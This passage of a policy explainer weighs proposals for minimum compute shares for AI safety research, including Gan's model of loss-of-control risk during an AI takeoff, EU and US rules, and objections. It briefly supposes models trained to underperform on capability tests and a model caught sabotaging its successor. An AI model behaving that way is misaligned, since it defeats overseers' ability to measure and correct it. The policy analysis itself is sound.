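| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | about 4–6% | two-thirds or more |
| Anthropic with a third of R&D for safety | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| AI Futures Project's example | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The two proposals would give safety research almost the same amount of compute, but capabilities research could continue fairly fast under the older one and would nearly stop under the newer one. People who think safety research has too few chips could therefore support either proposal, while those who think AI is advancing too fast have a reason to support only the newer one.

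The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, favours moving resources only after a warning sign. In its 2026 report on the employees' petition, it proposes thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from the riskiest automated research. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely, make models safer, or strengthen society's defences against new capabilities. The Institute doesn't think the evidence justifies this step yet, and it doesn't specify a share.

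Under its plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the figures in guidelines covering the thresholds, how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. CAISI would consult AI developers, chip makers and evaluators such as METR and Apollo. The Institute's list of groups to consult isn't meant to be complete, but it doesn't mention staff organisations or users. The Institute also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. Anthropic spends more than $84 million a day on compute and infrastructure.

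In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't sure the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs. A trigger suits that uncertainty because it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. But in the worst case the Institute considers, big jumps in capability come every week or even every day, and a regulator who only then began to discuss new compute shares would be far too late. The AI Futures Project adds that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise a milestone only after companies have passed a more dangerous one. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a small floor now, to work out the rules, and a trigger for raising it.

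### Gan's model: who should give up the chips

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two by modeling a single company over an 18-month "takeoff period". The period starts when AI fully automates programming and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

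The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger in any month is

danger = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to the next) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research adds to the stock of knowledge, which reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the usual 5% share, a month of research removes about 8% of the danger in every later month. Extra compute helps, but with diminishing returns:

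speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising safety's share from 5% to 25% makes learning only about 60% faster. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. At full speed, this probability is 75%.

Gan then lets a regulator raise safety's share on two conditions. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services grows with the square root of the compute behind them, so cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% reaches the 11.5% limit (√(35.2 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.885). If all the compute taken from customers goes to safety, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%.

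If safety gets more than a third of the compute at the start and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls further, to 51%, with the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against everything later, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. When Gan starts from a 25% probability at full speed instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

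Taking the chips from capabilities research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but means the company runs each dangerous model for longer. Customers keep their chips but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need when the takeoff ends. Gan calculates the effect of taking chips from each source, starting from the allocation with 14.8% for safety.

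| Where the next chips for safety come from | Reduction in total danger | Services lost | Reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use the freed chips as soon as the takeoff ends | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can't use them | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

The units are specific to the model, so only the comparisons matter. Taking compute from capabilities research is better for customers if they will be able to use less than 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff. Above that threshold, delay harms them so much that they would do better to give up some chips now.

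These probabilities come from a model, not from observation. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the 75% to 40%, which is also the group's guess, though for a somewhat different policy. Gan's results therefore can't show that the group is right about how much safety research helps. They also depend on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where it continues, a constant safety share with the same allowance leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

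Whether to take compute from customers or from capabilities research also depends on the starting split. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the compute instead of 50%, the developer loses less by taking chips from it than from customers, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capabilities research. The 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the capabilities research share could still be below 64%.

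The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the value customers place on extra compute falls. If that value falls faster than the square root implies, capabilities research should give up chips even at 50%. If it falls more slowly, the chips should come from customers. A regulator willing to take more than about 30% of customers' services would also do better to take some chips from research.

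Gan's result for Anthropic supports the direction of the 70/25 plan, which cuts only capabilities research and gives customers more compute, but it gives less support to the size of that cut. With a constant share and the smaller allowance, Gan's best rule never cuts capabilities research below about 41% of compute, compared with 5% in the plan.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests a split much closer to the plan, with 25% for safety, 7.7% for capabilities research and the rest for customers. These floors stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, floors adjusted to cause the same one-year delay cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. But if safety research produces no useful knowledge, the floors raise that probability by 5.4 points, because the company spends more months running dangerous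 models.

### What the rules require now

No law sets a minimum share of compute for safety research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Companies that sign it promise to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate resources, including compute, staff, money and access to information. Their boards have to oversee those resources.

The code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report when they put a model on the European market. The report must describe, among other things, the resources the signatory gave its internal evaluation teams and any independent evaluators. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. An official who saw an evaluation team's compute shrink from one report to the next could ask why. But the duty to describe resources covers evaluation, so a team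 like OpenAI's Superalignment might fall outside it.

Developers that don't sign the code may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from developers and thinks it may influence expectations elsewhere. A standard of "appropriate" compute could become a number if the AI Office began comparing companies' reports.

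American rules are further from setting a minimum share. The White House accord, Gan points out, sets aside no compute for safety research. Two bills in Congress would require reporting. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that turn out, unprompted, to be able to speed up AI research substantially. Officials could use these reports to argue for a minimum share, but neither provision sets one.

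### Objections and replies

**Safety research can speed up capabilities.** The AI Futures Project accepts this and assumes that its 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. Gan's formula gives an idea of how much that matters:

length of takeoff in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% ÷ capabilities share))

The takeoff lasts 18 months if capabilities research gets 50% of compute, and about 33 months if it gets 5%. If help from safety research raises the effective share from 5% to 10%, the takeoff lasts about 28 months, so this side effect would undo a third of the delay. To address this, the group proposes measuring capabilities regularly and changing the floors if models improve too fast. A company could train its models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further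 on the tested tasks.

Gan's results are a good argument for the pilot. When a regulator fixes constant shares with the 11.5% allowance, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk, provided that the research doesn't also advance capabilities. Not knowing whether it does can add 5.9 points. A pilot at 5% could help to find out at low risk.

**Companies will relabel their work.** Publication makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it does nothing about the 70% share for customers, where a company could hide research behind an outside firm. Auditors would have to check for this, though the group thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough without them. That seems optimistic, because American law protects so few of the employees who would notice. The rule against training on customer data would also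 deprive companies of information they now use to improve their products.

**Constant shares are crude.** The AI Futures Project raises this objection to its own plan. A fixed 5% share for capabilities research adds most of its extra time early, when models are relatively weak, but extra time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and the models can help with safety research. A minimum share also gives no guidance on what a company should do when it catches a model trying to sabotage its successor, whereas a risk cap could reward the company for withdrawing that model.

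A company could also offset a minimum share by buying more compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, 5% of the total after about 20 months will equal 50% of the original total.

The main reply is that anyone with access to the logs can check whether a company met a minimum share, whereas a risk cap depends on assessors' estimates and may be impossible to meet. In Gan's companion model, if safety research were half as productive as assumed, a company that met the cap would fall 25 months behind, twice the delay the regulator allows. A minimum share fixes the length of the delay but leaves the level of risk uncertain.

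Shares could also change on a schedule, but Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about the direction. Gan's best rules give safety the most compute at the start of the takeoff, while the group wants most of the extra time near the end. Which is better depends largely on how quickly AI improves safety research. In Gan's model, favouring the end can be better only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive during the takeoff. The group's increase from 5% to 25% is easier to reconcile with Gan's result, because the 5% stage could come before the takeoff begins.

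**China would catch up.** The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A domestic floor could therefore delay American companies by about a year before China caught up. By Gan's formula, leaving 5% of compute for capabilities research would delay the end of the takeoff by 15 months, which is too long unless side effects from safety research shorten the delay.

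The group replies that China might slow down too, that the government could lift the floors if China came close, and that American companies are so poorly protected against state hackers that China might get their best models even if those companies race ahead. The last point is the strongest, but only if companies use the extra time to improve their security, which a compute floor doesn't require. The Institute for Progress would rather lengthen the American lead first, with tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. Publishing safety research would also help Chinese developers, and this is partly the aim, because safer Chinese models benefit everyone else.

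**A government could misuse the power to set minimum shares.** The Institute for Progress warns against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project considers minimum shares less open to misuse than a risk cap. The same percentages would apply to every leading company, so an official couldn't easily use them to punish one that had fallen out of favour. A bribe to ignore a violation would also be easier to expose than a biased risk estimate.

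That holds for the percentages, but equal shares don't burden every company equally. A developer with many customers could fill its 70% easily, while a newcomer with few might have to leave chips idle. Officials could also use the exceptions to favour a company, by letting it redact more of its safety research or by counting a doubtful customer as genuine. Publishing each company's shares and the reasons for every exception would help staff and rivals spot such favours.
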